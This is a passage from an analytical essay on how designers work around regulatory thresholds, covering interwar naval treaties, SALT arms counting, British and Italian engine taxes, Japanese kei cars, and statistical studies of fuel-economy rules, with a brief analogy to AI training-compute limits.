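This gave designers a reason to put many small guns on a large hull. According to the 1931 article, a 6-inch gun could fire two or three times as fast as an 8-inch one. Japan's four Mogami-class ships carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, and the American Brooklyn class carried fifteen 6-inch guns. Both navies made up for the cap on gun size with more guns and faster fire, which the rule did not limit.

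From 1939, Japan converted the four light cruisers of the Mogami class into heavy cruisers by replacing each ship's five triple turrets with five twin turrets carrying 8-inch guns. This broke no rule, because Japan's treaty obligations had ended in 1936, but the neatness of the swap suggests that the designers had prepared for it. Japan also built the seaplane tenders *Chitose* and *Chiyoda* so that shipyards could easily turn them into carriers, and converted both during the war. In such cases, part of the redesign is keeping open the option to exceed the cap later.

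The Mogami class's guns were a case of substitution, but Japan misreported the ships' tonnage. It declared 8,500 tons for each ship, when the true figure was about 11,000. Naval Gazing calls the class "probably the most egregious violators of the treaty tonnage limit". The false figure put each ship under 10,000 tons and understated the total for the four ships by about 10,000 tons, a tenth of Japan's whole allowance for light cruisers.

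### Germany's Deutschland class

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles, rather than the Washington treaty, limited Germany's navy. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) gives the allowance as six armoured ships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats. New armoured ships could not exceed 10,000 tons, which was enough for a slow coastal defence ship but far too little for a modern battleship.

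The Washington rules limited ships of the same 10,000 tons to 8-inch guns, but Versailles set no limit on calibre. Germany gave *Deutschland* and two sister ships six 11-inch guns each. Welding saved weight in the hull, and diesel engines gave the ships a very long range and a speed of about 26 knots or more. They could outgun any treaty cruiser and outrun most battleships of the time. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the world had only seven battlecruisers, and *Deutschland* was possibly the only other type able to hunt treaty cruisers.

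*Deutschland* was more powerful than other ships of its size mainly because of the choice of guns and engines. Cheating also contributed, as the ship weighed about 10,600 tons, 6% over the limit, and its sisters were heavier still. But the extra weight doesn't explain why a ship of roughly cruiser size had 11-inch guns.

### The capsizing of the Tomozuru

The London treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan was limited to 105,500 tons of destroyers and wanted more ships that could launch torpedoes, so it designed torpedo boats just small enough to be exempt. The Chidori class had a planned displacement of 535 tons and carried three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes, a heavy load for such a small hull. Guns and tubes sit above the deck, and the more weight a ship carries high up, the less strongly it rights itself when a wave rolls it. On 12 March 1934 one of the boats,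 *Tomozuru*, capsized in heavy weather, and about 100 of its crew died.

The navy then checked the stability of all its ships and found the same weakness elsewhere. It had to rebuild the new Hatsuharu-class destroyers, whose designers had tried to give a ship of about 1,400 tons nearly the same weapons as much larger destroyers. The navy also added ballast and hull bulges to *Ryūjō*, which needed more work after a typhoon damaged the fleet in September 1935. By 1936 its standard displacement had reached about 10,400 tons, almost a third more than planned.

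Japanese designers had given up too much stability, which the rule did not measure. The mistake killed people and forced Japan to repair the ships, which became heavier as the weight that designers had left out was restored. Anyone who compared only guns and declared tons in 1933 would have overestimated how well the substitution had worked.

| Ships | Declared or planned tons | Actual tons | What remains as evidence of substitution |
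|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson class | up to 35,000 | 33,300–33,700, plus 2,870 of water | Perhaps the water, on a disputed reading |
| Myōkō class | 10,000 | about 11,600 | Little |
| *Ryūjō* | 7,900 | 10,400 after rebuilding | The choice of a size that did not count |
| Mogami class | 8,500 | about 11,000 | The many 6.1-inch guns and the later exchange |
| *Deutschland* | 10,000 | about 10,600 | The 11-inch guns and diesel engines |

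### What the treaties did stop

None of these ships replaced a battleship. By Krepon's figures, the Washington treaty led the United States to give up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, including many still under construction. With a few exceptions, the treaty barred new capital ships for ten years, and the London treaty extended the pause to the end of 1936. Krepon nevertheless calls the pause "a fiction", because the competition continued in other types of ship.

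The caps could still hold down a fleet's strength, because cruisers were a poor substitute for battleships. A 16-inch shell is about eight times as heavy as an 8-inch one, so a cruiser with 8-inch guns could not do the work of a ship with 16-inch guns, however many turrets it had. The caps also limited how far navies cheated. Naval Gazing argues that it was better to face a "10,000-ton" cruiser that really weighed 12,000 tons than a 20,000-ton ship with 10-inch guns. Navies had to tell each other the length, width and draught of new capital ships and carriers, and from 1930 of most smaller warships too, so a rival could estimate a ship's weight. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30% by giving a false draught, and that anything more would have become obvious.

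Tight budgets are a rival explanation for the pause. Krepon quotes Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, as blaming Congress and the president rather than the treaty for the shortage of new American ships. Even in 1936, the United States did not plan to reach its permitted strength until 1942, so the permitted total was not holding its navy back. The limits on individual ships, however, clearly changed designs, since *Nelson* was nine knots slower than the G3.

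Negotiators also closed loopholes as designers found them. The 1930 treaty brought small carriers under the limits and set total tonnages for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Because destroyers had been growing, it let each navy put no more than 16% of its destroyer tonnage into ships above 1,500 tons. The 1936 treaty, printed in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, suspended the building of 8-inch cruisers and limited new light cruisers to 8,000 tons. It also barred new capital ships between 10,000 and 17,500 tons, so that navies could not build oversized cruisers and classify them as battleships. Governments had to announce a ship's weight, guns, horsepower and speed at least four months before laying it down.

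Each correction took years, and some opened new gaps. The line at 6.1 inches led to the Mogami class, and the exemption at 600 tons led to the *Tomozuru*. New clauses also could not bind countries that left. Japan and Italy did not sign the 1936 treaty, so its tighter limits applied to navies already more inclined to keep to them.

### Escalator clauses

A country that obeys a ceiling risks falling behind one that does not. An escalator clause addresses this risk by raising the limit under stated conditions. In the 1930 treaty, the totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines bound only the United States, Britain and Japan. If shipbuilding by a country outside the three threatened one of them, the threatened country could announce an increase in its own totals, and the other two could then make proportionate increases.

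The 1936 treaty had two such mechanisms, which people often confuse. The first lowered the largest permitted battleship gun from 16 to 14 inches, but automatically restored 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers failed to agree by 1 April 1937. The second let signatories depart from the limits, after giving notice and consulting for three months, if a country outside the treaty built ships that exceeded them. In an article for the naval history website Navy General Board, Matthew Wright shows that the automatic clause changed only the guns. The increase in battleship size from 35,000 to 45,000 tons came from separate talks that began in March 1938 and produced a protocol on 30 June.

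Japan refused the 14-inch limit, as expected, and the automatic clause took effect, but it helped the Americans more than the British. Britain had already had to order the guns for its next battleships, so the King George V class kept 14-inch guns. The Americans were on a later schedule and gave the North Carolina class 16-inch guns. In the 1938 talks, Britain wanted a limit near 40,000 tons, partly because its home docks could not take ships wider than 110 feet, but the Americans wanted and got at least 45,000.

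These escalator clauses responded to what rivals built. To address thresholds becoming outdated, the Washington treaty required a conference after eight years to consider whether technical and scientific developments called for changes. An escalator clause keeps those who obey a limit from being put at a disadvantage, while a review can also tighten a limit that technology has made too loose.

### Counting missile launchers in SALT I

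In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union made a similar choice about what to count. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in May 1972 with a treaty on missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement on missiles that could reach the other country. The Interim Agreement limited the number of launchers, meaning the silos of land-based missiles and the launch tubes of submarines, but not the number of warheads. Each side could use satellites to count silos and submarines under construction, but could not see how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone.

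| | United States, 1972 | United States, 1979 | Soviet Union, 1972 | Soviet Union, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,618 | 1,398 |
| Submarine launchers | 656 | 656 | 740 | 950 |
| Strategic warheads | about 5,700 | about 9,200 | about 2,500 | about 5,000 |

The Soviet launcher figures for 1972 include some still under construction, and the warhead totals are American estimates that also cover bombers. Over seven years the number of launchers hardly changed, but American warheads increased by about 60% and Soviet warheads doubled.

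Most of the growth came from multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). A missile with MIRVs carries a small powered stage that changes course slightly between releases, so each warhead falls on a different target. By 1979 the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles with about ten each. These 1,046 launchers carried about 6,600 warheads.

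The dates suggest that MIRVs were not a response to the treaty. The United States first flew both missiles in August 1968, more than a year before the talks began, and had both in service by 1971. It wanted to get past Soviet missile defences and to cover more targets without buying more missiles. The Soviet Union did not test MIRVs until 1973, but it had begun work on the missiles that carried them before 1972. The negotiators knew about the problem, and in 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections and proposed a ban on production that would have allowed the testing it still needed to do.

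MIRVs thus resemble threshold obsolescence more than design substitution, because both countries were developing them independently of the rule. The agreement may still have encouraged them, since putting more warheads on each missile was an obvious way to keep expanding an arsenal once launchers were frozen. Deployment also continued after the treaty on missile defences had removed much of the original American reason for MIRVs. This is weak evidence that the launcher cap was responsible, because a programme with money, factories and military support often continues after its first purpose has gone.

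A dispute over missile size comes closer to design substitution. The Interim Agreement barred converting silos for light missiles into silos for modern heavy ones, but the two sides never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The United States declared its own definition, which the Soviet Union did not accept. The Soviet Union then put a new missile, the SS-19, into modified silos that had held the much smaller SS-11. The SS-19 could carry several times the payload and up to six warheads.

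### From launchers to warheads

SALT II, signed in June 1979, limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and later to 2,250. Within that total it allowed no more than 1,200 launchers for missiles with MIRVs. It also limited the warheads on each type of missile, with a maximum of ten on a new land-based one. Inspectors still could not look inside the missiles, so the treaty counted launchers by missile type. If either side had tested a missile type with MIRVs, every launcher for that type counted as a MIRV launcher, even if the missile in it had a single warhead. The United States never ratified SALT II, but both countries broadly kept to its limits for several years.

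START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers with 6,000 warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. Each missile type counted as having an agreed number of warheads, and inspectors could visit bases to check that a missile carried no more. These limits on warheads closed the gap that SALT I had left in 1972, but START left a smaller gap for bombers. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it could carry. New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile, but it still counted each bomber as one.

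The timing of these changes depended largely on inspection. In 1972 both sides understood that warheads mattered more than silos, but they could agree only on a unit that each could verify from a distance. They could count something closer to the real danger once they let inspectors in. Tighter definitions alone would not have been enough, because neither side would have trusted the other's figures.

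### What design records can establish

Design records can show whether a treaty limit shaped a particular ship or missile, and how. *Ryūjō*'s planned size, the definition of an aircraft carrier in force when Japan laid it down, and the absence of any successor after that definition changed all suggest that the treaty shaped its design. The dates of the first MIRV tests suggest that treaty limits did not prompt the development of MIRVs. Records of actual weight, unlike declared tonnages, show that the *Pensacola* stayed within the limit and the Myōkō class exceeded it.

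We cannot tell from these cases how often substitution happens. Historians write about *Ryūjō* and *Deutschland* because the ships are odd, and write less about ordinary destroyers that met their limits by being a little weaker. Estimating a rate would require data on every ship designed under the treaties, including rejected designs, and a way to judge what each navy would have built without the limits. Five navies are too few for that, especially since each watched what the others were building. The carrier gap, for example, existed for eight years, and the only ship laid down to exploit it was Japanese. That could mean that such redesign was rarely worthwhile, or that the other navies had enough carrier tonnage left not to need it.

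## Engines built to tax formulas

Car makers are easier to study than navies, because there were dozens of them and many sold cars in several countries with different taxes. Britain, Italy and Japan each taxed or classified cars by some measure of engine size, and makers in all three found ways to get more power from an engine of the same official size.

### The formula behind the British tax

The Royal Automobile Club (RAC), the main organisation of British motorists, devised its horsepower rating in 1906:

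rating = D² × N / 2.5

D is the bore, the width of a cylinder in inches, and N is the number of cylinders. In his history of the tax in the Society of Automotive Historians' *Automotive History Review* (2015), Anders Clausager explains that the club wanted to help buyers compare cars, not to state their power scientifically. The government first used the rating in 1909 for a tax with a few wide bands, and later brought in the charge of £1 per horsepower.

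The formula leaves out the stroke, the distance a piston travels, because it assumes every piston moves at 1,000 feet a minute. At a fixed speed, a piston with a longer stroke makes fewer strokes, so power depends only on the pressure and the piston's area. With an average pressure of 90 pounds per square inch and one working stroke in four, a cylinder produces 90 × 0.785D² × 1,000 ÷ 4, or about 17,700D² foot-pounds a minute. One horsepower is 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, so this is 0.54D² horsepower. If three-quarters of that reaches the shaft, the cylinder delivers D²/2.5 horsepower.

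The assumed piston speed was probably too low from the start. Sir Peter Bennett, a member of Parliament whose companies supplied car parts, recalled in Hansard (1947) that early engines typically had a four-inch bore and a four-and-a-half-inch stroke and ran at about 1,800 revolutions a minute. Their pistons would have moved at 1,350 feet a minute. Designers then lengthened the stroke and raised engine speeds towards 3,000 revolutions a minute, and neither change affected the rating.

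The Austin Seven, a very small car launched in 1922, soon had four cylinders with a bore of 2.2 inches. Its rating was therefore

2.2² × 4 / 2.5 ≈ 7.7 horsepower.

According to Motor Sport, the tax office charged any fraction of 0.1 or more as a whole horsepower, so the owner paid £8 a year. The first few cars, which had narrower cylinders and a rating of 7.2, were also taxed at £8, so Austin could enlarge the engine from 696 to 747 cubic centimetres (cc) without raising the tax. The larger engine actually produced about 10.5 horsepower.

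Two versions of a bigger car, the Austin Twelve, had the same bore but different strokes.

| | Austin Twelve, 1921 | Austin Twelve, 1926 |
|---|---|---|
| Bore | 72 mm | 72 mm |
| Stroke | 102 mm | 114.5 mm |
| Displacement | 1,661 cc | 1,861 cc |
| Actual power | 20 horsepower | 27 horsepower |
| Tax at £1 per horsepower | £13 | £13 |

The tax stayed the same, although displacement, the volume the pistons sweep through, rose by 12% and power by 35%. Since power rose more than displacement, the longer stroke was not the only improvement.

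A designer could also keep the displacement and cut the tax, by making the cylinders narrower or using fewer of them. The formula gives these ratings for a two-litre engine:

| Cylinders | Stroke equal to bore | Stroke 1.5 times bore |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.4 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 21.0 | 16.0 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 17.6 |

Clausager notes that British buyers expected a two-litre car to have a rating of no more than 16. Only the four- and six-cylinder engines with long strokes would have met that expectation.

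### How far the tax changed British engines

The average stroke of British car engines rose from 1.12 times the bore in 1907 to 1.37 times by 1911, two years after the first tax, and 1.52 times by 1924. Historians nevertheless disagree about how much the tax mattered. William Plowden thought that by 1920 it was basic to the whole strategy of the British industry. The economists George Maxcy and Aubrey Silberston thought it almost certainly encouraged both long strokes and small engines. Roy Church rejected the claim that the tax had created the small British car, partly because French and German engines were similar even though, he wrote, those countries had no vehicle tax.

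Clausager replies that France and Germany did tax cars by displacement in the 1920s, France until 1934 and Germany until 1933. This answers Church on the size of the engines but not their shape, because a tax on displacement gives no reason to prefer a long stroke. Long strokes were also common outside Britain in the early 1920s, so the British tax may only have reinforced a general fashion at that time.

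The evidence from the 1930s is stronger. Better fuels allowed engines to compress the mixture more before burning it, but designers needed to put the valves above the cylinders to take full advantage of this. Wide cylinders leave more room for such valves, and a short stroke reduces piston speed and wear. In other countries, cylinders became wider and strokes shorter, but British engines mostly did not change in this way. In a sample of small engines from 1938–39, the stroke averaged 1.56 times the bore in 13 British designs and 1.19 times in 16 from the rest of Europe. The German Opel Olympia's 1.5-litre engine had a bore larger than its stroke. In Britain it was rated at 16 horsepower, when most 1.5-litre cars were rated at 12.

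Some British designs also suggest this. Lagonda's twelve-cylinder luxury car, whose buyers cared less about tax, had a stroke only 1.12 times its bore and a rating of 42. Ford's Model A usually had a 3.3-litre engine rated at 23.8, but for Britain Ford made a two-litre version with a narrower bore, rated at 14.9. Morris sold almost no 10-horsepower cars abroad in 1935–37, and instead sold a nearly identical model there with a 12-horsepower engine. At home the smaller engine outsold the larger by about two to one, although it made the car only £5 cheaper to buy.

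The tax therefore seems to have prolonged the production of long-stroke engines after other countries had moved on, more than it led to their invention. British makers gave up some durability at high speed, much as Japanese warship designers gave up stability, and were slow to adopt overhead valves.

### Small cars and exports

Critics blamed the tax for weak exports. Time's *Autos Shift into High* reported the view that small British cars could not compete abroad and that separate export models were expensive to make. Christopher Shawcross, the MP who proposed a flat tax in 1947, compared the system to a "vast framework of innumerable pigeon holes". Makers built a different model for each one. In 1936 Morris offered eight models between 8 and 25 horsepower, including three whose six-cylinder engines differed only in bore. The American firm Chevrolet could build a million cars a year with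 one engine, and sold them for about the price of a small British car.

Clausager gives figures that weaken this complaint. Britain exported 18.5% of the cars it made in 1934–38, against 5.9% for the United States, although the United States exported nearly three times as many cars. British small cars were also cheaper than German or French ones. Some of this success came from lower tariffs within the British Empire, which took about 80% of Britain's car exports. The figures therefore don't prove that the tax helped, but they make it hard to argue that it ruined the industry.

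The horsepower tax and a customs duty of one-third on foreign cars both protected the home market against imports. When the government suspended the duty in 1924, imports roughly doubled to almost 50,000 the next year, even though the horsepower tax still applied, so the duty must have provided much of the protection. Sir John Anderson, the finance minister, still called the horsepower tax "a valuable form of protection" in Hansard (1944), but also said that it might have helped to produce a special type of engine for the home market.

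### From bore to displacement to a flat rate

By the end of the war, almost nobody defended the formula. Hugh Dalton, the next finance minister, told Parliament that "the cylinder bore, like other bores, has no friends," according to Hansard (1945). He proposed to charge £1 for each 100 cc of displacement instead, which would remove the reward for a long stroke. The owners of an Opel Olympia and a long-stroke British car of the same displacement would each pay £15.

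The new tax applied to cars first registered from January 1947 and lasted a year. It still rose with engine size, and makers by then wanted a flat rate so that they could build larger cars for export. From January 1948 the owners of all these newer cars paid a flat £10. Dalton said his aim was "to divorce design from taxation" (Hansard, 1947).

British engines then changed shape slowly, because makers carried old engines over into new cars. The 1959 Ford Anglia had a one-litre engine with a bore of 81 mm and a stroke of only 48 mm. The RAC formula would have rated it at about 16 horsepower, twice the usual rating for a prewar British car of that displacement. The change supports the view that the tax had constrained engine design, but engineers also had better fuels and materials by 1959.

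France and Germany taxed displacement again after 1945, which seems to have limited engine size. In 1955, 7.5% of new cars in Britain had engines above 2.5 litres, compared with 0.5% in Germany and 0.2% in France. Incomes and fuel prices may explain part of the gap. But the French tax rose so steeply above about three litres that, in Clausager's account, it hastened the end of luxury makers such as Delahaye and Talbot. These makers had no cheap way to get a large engine's power from a small one.

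### Italy's two-litre line

A turbocharger increases an engine's power without changing its displacement. An engine's power depends on how much fuel it burns, and so on how much air it takes in. An ordinary engine draws in air at roughly atmospheric pressure, so its displacement limits how much it can take in with each stroke. A turbocharger uses the exhaust gas to spin a turbine, which drives a compressor that forces more air into the same cylinders, so the engine can burn more fuel.

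Italy taxed large engines heavily from the 1970s. In the 1980s buyers paid value added tax (VAT) of 38% on a new petrol car above 2,000 cc, and 18% or later 19% on a smaller one. When the lower rate was 18%, a car above the threshold cost about 17% more than a smaller-engined car with the same pre-tax price.

Ferrari first responded by accepting less power. Its 308 sports cars had a 2,926 cc eight-cylinder engine, and for Italian buyers Ferrari narrowed the bore from 81 to 66.8 mm, reducing the displacement to 1,991 cc. The resulting 208 GTB of 1980 had about 28% less power than the 308 of the same year. In 1982 Ferrari added a turbocharger, and the small engine then produced nearly as much power as the large one.

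| Car | Displacement | Turbocharged | Power (metric horsepower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrari 208 GTB, 1980 | 1,991 cc | No | 155 |
| Ferrari 308 GTBi, 1980 | 2,926 cc | No | 214 |
| Ferrari 208 GTB Turbo, 1982 | 1,991 cc | Yes | 220 |
| Ferrari 308 GTB Quattrovalvole, 1982 | 2,926 cc | No | 240 |
| Maserati Biturbo, Italian version | 1,996 cc | Yes, two | 180 |
| Maserati Biturbo, early export version | 2,491 cc | Yes, two | about 190 |

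Ferrari moved from honest compliance with the 208 GTB to design substitution with the 208 Turbo. It sold the larger engine without a turbocharger in other countries, which is a very good comparison for judging the tax's effect. The Maserati Biturbo, launched in 1981, is less clear-cut. Its export versions had larger engines but kept both turbochargers, so the tax explains the two-litre displacement better than it explains the turbochargers. Porsche and Saab were also selling turbocharged cars in the 1970s with no Italian tax to avoid, so turbochargers would have made displacement a worse guide to power even without the tax.

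Turbochargers added cost and heat, and the driver had to wait for the turbine to speed up before the extra power arrived. But someone who wanted a fast car and would otherwise have paid the higher tax could tolerate these drawbacks.

### Japan's kei cars

Japan created the *kei* class of very small cars in 1949 to encourage car ownership and help its motor industry. The class has limits on both the engine and the body. *Kei* cars qualify for lower taxes and cheaper insurance, and in many areas their owners do not have to prove that they have a parking space. Makers can legally build larger cars, but the buyers of those cars lose these advantages.

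| From | Largest engine | Greatest length | Greatest width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 360 cc | 3.0 m | 1.3 m |
| 1976 | 550 cc | 3.2 m | 1.4 m |
| 1990 | 660 cc | 3.3 m | 1.4 m |
| 1998 | 660 cc | 3.4 m | 1.48 m |

Makers raised power within the engine limit even before they had turbochargers. Daihatsu's Fellow produced 23 metric horsepower from 356 cc in 1966. Four years later, the fastest version of its successor produced 40 from an engine of the same size. The first turbocharged cars in the class appeared in 1983, and in 1987 Suzuki's Alto Works produced 64 horsepower from 543 cc, more power per litre than the Ferrari 208 Turbo.

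The makers then informally agreed to limit engines to 64 horsepower. The agreement capped output directly, so makers could no longer advertise a higher figure by improving the turbocharger. It has held through the increase in the engine size limit to 660 cc and more than three decades of better engines. The agreement clearly restrains at least some designs, since Caterham, a British sports car maker outside it, has sold a *kei* car in Japan with 80 horsepower from a 660 cc Suzuki engine.

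With power capped, makers could still reduce weight. Suzuki's Cappuccino, a two-seat sports car of 1991, weighed only 725 kilograms. Makers could also make cars taller, because the height limit of two metres left plenty of room. Since the 1990s many of the most popular *kei* cars have been tall and boxy, with a surprising amount of space inside. These redesigns hardly defeat a rule meant to produce small, affordable cars.

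The limits on size and engine capacity have drawbacks. A narrow body leaves little room for protection in a side collision, and the government allowed longer and wider cars in 1998 partly to improve safety. Small engines have to work hard on motorways, and most of these cars are sold only in Japan. Even so, *kei* cars account for more than a third of new car sales there. The rule has achieved much of its purpose, although makers have designed cars right up to nearly every limit it sets.

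### Bad measures and measures that go bad

The British formula mismeasured power from the beginning, and designers could exploit it with tools they already had. Displacement was a much better measure until turbochargers became practical in ordinary cars. A government could have found the flaw in the British formula by examining it in 1909, but defining displacement more carefully would not have prevented the problem that turbochargers later caused.

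Training compute resembles engine displacement more than cylinder bore. It was a reasonable guide to a model's abilities until developers began to improve those abilities with extra inference compute, much as a turbocharger raises an engine's power without increasing its displacement.

A regulator can respond to a new technology by capping output, as the Japanese makers did, or by correcting the measure. Motor racing's governing body corrected the measure in the 1980s by multiplying a turbocharged engine's displacement by 1.4 before assigning the car to a class. Ferrari designed its 288 GTO for a class with a 4,000 cc limit and gave it a 2,855 cc turbocharged engine, which counted as 3,997 cc.

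## Statistical studies of cars near regulatory lines

The Ferrari 208 and the long-stroke British engines show that a tax can change a car's design, but not how often makers respond this way or what it costs. Governments record the weight and official fuel economy of every model on sale, so economists can look across a whole market for bunching near regulatory lines. They have found it in the United States and Japan. In Europe, researchers have compared cars' official emissions with the fuel drivers actually burn.

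### Rounding up American fuel economy

The US gas-guzzler tax rises in steps as a car's official fuel economy falls. A maker pays nothing on a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon (mpg) or more, $1,000 on one just below that line, and $1,300 on one just below 21.5. The steps continue down to 12.5 mpg, below which the tax is $7,700. The official label on a new car creates milder steps because it rounds fuel economy to the nearest whole number, so a rating of 29.4 appears as 29 and a rating of 29.5 as 30.

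Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, examined how American fuel economy ratings were distributed around these lines. Without the lines, a rating should end in .5 about as often as in .4. Sallee and Slemrod found that makers had adjusted ratings precisely, so that cars just qualified for the lower tax or the higher number on the label. No tax depends on how the label rounds, so the hope of extra sales must have been enough to make them adjust ratings for the label.

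The changes in the ratings were small. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year saves less than three gallons if the car does 22.5 mpg instead of 22.4. The ratings alone don't show whether a maker improved the car, perhaps with different tyres or gearing, or only got a better test result.

### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan has set fuel-economy standards since 1979, with targets that fall in steps as cars get heavier. Under the standard for 2010, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car of 1,510 kilograms and 10.5 for one of 1,520 kilograms. Each maker's average fuel economy, weighted by sales, had to reach the average target for the cars it sold. A maker could cut the target for a 1,510-kilogram car by almost a fifth by adding ten kilograms.

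*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) uses official records of all new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. The records list about 1,100 to 1,700 versions a year, counting each combination of engine and transmission separately. Ito and Sallee sorted the versions into 10-kilogram groups, measured the bunching at each step by the usual curve-fitting method, and assumed that the surplus came from the range of weights immediately below the step. The table gives their results for ordinary cars at four of the steps in force until 2008.

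| Weight at the step | Target below and above the step (km per litre) | Versions at the step, compared with the number expected | Average weight added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,270 kg | 16 and 13 | 2.5 times | 147 kg |
| 1,520 kg | 13 and 10.5 | 3.8 times | 115 kg |
| 1,770 kg | 10.5 and 8.9 | 3.5 times | 129 kg |
| 2,020 kg | 8.9 and 7.8 | 8.5 times | 121 kg |

In 2009 the government introduced a new standard with more steps at different weights, and the clusters moved to the new steps. This is hard to explain except as a response to the rule. Ito and Sallee estimate that under the old standard makers had made about 10% of versions heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms, or roughly a tenth of the car's weight. They estimate smaller increases under the new standard, of 47 to 92 kilograms depending on the step, partly because the steps are narrower and the method assumes that no car moved up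 more than one step. If some cars moved further, the true increases were larger under both standards.

The method gives a kind of rate that design records cannot supply, but it does not identify the cars that make up the 10%. About four of every 15 versions at the 1,520-kilogram step would have been there anyway, and the data do not show which four. To learn why a maker chose the weight of one particular car, a researcher would still need the maker's own papers.

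A subsidy introduced in 2009 let Ito and Sallee estimate the cost of such changes. Buyers received $1,000 if a model met the new target for its weight, or $700 if it was a very small *kei* car. The researchers matched 675 versions sold in both 2008 and 2012 and examined how makers had changed those that qualified. Most of the ordinary cars that qualified had gained both fuel economy and weight. For *kei* cars, the target hardly varied with weight, and most that qualified had improved their fuel economy while getting slightly lighter. *Kei* buyers may care more about fuel than other buyers do, but the contrast is what one would expect if the steps caused the extra weight.

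Ito and Sallee estimate from these choices that changing a car's weight by 100 kilograms costs its maker and buyer together about $1,600, roughly the same as cutting its fuel use by one litre per 100 kilometres. They assume that the cost rises with the square of the change, so a 50-kilogram change would cost about $400. If that is right, adding weight to reach a step is worthwhile only when the step is close.

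The added weight also endangers pedestrians and people in other cars. Ito and Sallee multiplied the extra 110 kilograms by an estimate of how weight affects the chance of a fatal crash, and by $9.3 million per life, to get about $2,000 for each car made heavier. If a tenth of the 5 million new cars sold in Japan each year are made heavier, the harm is about $1 billion a year, with roughly 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's cars. The dollar figure excludes the extra fuel.

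They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and its weakest step is using the number of versions to stand in for the number of cars. They counted each version once, whether it sold hundreds of cars or tens of thousands, because the available sales figures lumped versions together. The better the heavier versions sold, the greater the actual harm would be.

Linking the target to weight spreads the burden more evenly, but credit trading does so at lower cost. High (2018), in *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds*, reports that Ito and Sallee's published study found the weight-based standard cheaper than a single standard for all cars without trading. But it was twice as costly as a single standard that let makers who beat it sell credits to those who missed it. Under a single standard with trading, a maker of heavy cars can buy credits and gains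 nothing by adding weight.

### Larger cars in the United States

The United States had a single fuel-economy standard for all passenger cars until about 2011. It then adopted targets that depend on a car's footprint, the area between the four wheels, with lower targets for larger cars. According to Resources' *How Much Do Regulations for Fuel Economy and Emissions Incentivize the Production*, the transport department feared that carmakers would otherwise comply by building smaller cars, which might be less safe in a crash.

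In *Design incentives to increase vehicle size*, Whitefoot and Skerlos (2012) tried to predict the response before the market had time to adjust. In their model, competing car companies could change a car's dimensions, add fuel-saving technology, or give up acceleration for better fuel economy. Science & Enterprise reports that the simulations covered 473 vehicles and 21 scenarios, which differed in what buyers wanted. Cars grew in every scenario except one, which assumed that buyers cared little about size and a great deal about acceleration. In the other 20, average size rose by 2% to 32%, which reduced the expected improvement in fuel economy by 1 to 4 mpg and raised carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions by 5% to 15%.

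The main weakness is that all of these cars were simulated, and the range of 2% to 32% is so wide that the effect could be a minor problem or could defeat the policy. Resources reports that the average footprint of new vehicles rose by about 4% between 2011 and 2022, which is near the bottom of the range. That rise doesn't isolate the rule's effect, because buyers were also moving from cars to larger kinds of vehicle, and may have done so under any standard.

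*Resources* compares the dollar value of the credits makers earned for enlarging a vehicle with the value buyers placed on the extra space. At 2022 credit values, going from 45 to 55 square feet, about the difference between a Toyota Prius v and a Mercedes S-Class, earned the maker about $2,700 in credits if fuel economy stayed the same. Buyers valued the extra space at about $12,000, so demand was by far the stronger incentive. But bigger cars also cost more to build, and where that added cost nearly equaled what buyers would pay, the credits could have decided whether a maker enlarged the car. The credits earned were usually worth less than $2,700, because bigger cars usually burn more fuel.

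### When a car counts as a truck

American makers can also get an easier target by having a vehicle classified as a light truck. Since the 1970s, fuel-economy rules have been more lenient for light trucks than for cars, because vehicles that haul cargo need to be larger and heavier. Light trucks are also exempt from the gas-guzzler tax. A vehicle qualifies through physical features, such as a flat cargo floor or enough ground clearance for rough terrain, even if it never carries cargo. According to S&P Global, most sport utility vehicles (SUVs) and the car-like "crossovers" derived from them qualify, although people mostly use them to carry passengers.

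Subaru's Outback was reclassified as a light truck for the 2005 model year. The definition required a ground clearance of 20 centimetres, or just under 7.9 inches, and the earlier car had a minimum of 7.3 inches. Subaru raised the body to give up to 8.7 inches of clearance and moved the rear bumper. According to Grist's *Subaru Outback to Become “Light Truck” to Avoid Fuel Economy Rules*, these changes put even the sedan in a category with a fuel economy standard of 21.2 mpg instead of 27.5.

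Subaru gave a different reason in a statement published by The Auto Channel (2004). It said it had redesigned the car mainly because customers wanted SUV features, including higher ground clearance and bumpers shaped for steep slopes. Few buyers probably cared about slope angles, but many wanted a car that looked ready for a rough track, and crossovers were selling well. Either motive could have led to the same car. The new clearance was also well above the 7.9-inch minimum, which would have been enough for a maker interested only in the category. The timing and the bumper make avoidance likely, but they do not show that Subaru would have built a lower car under a different rule.

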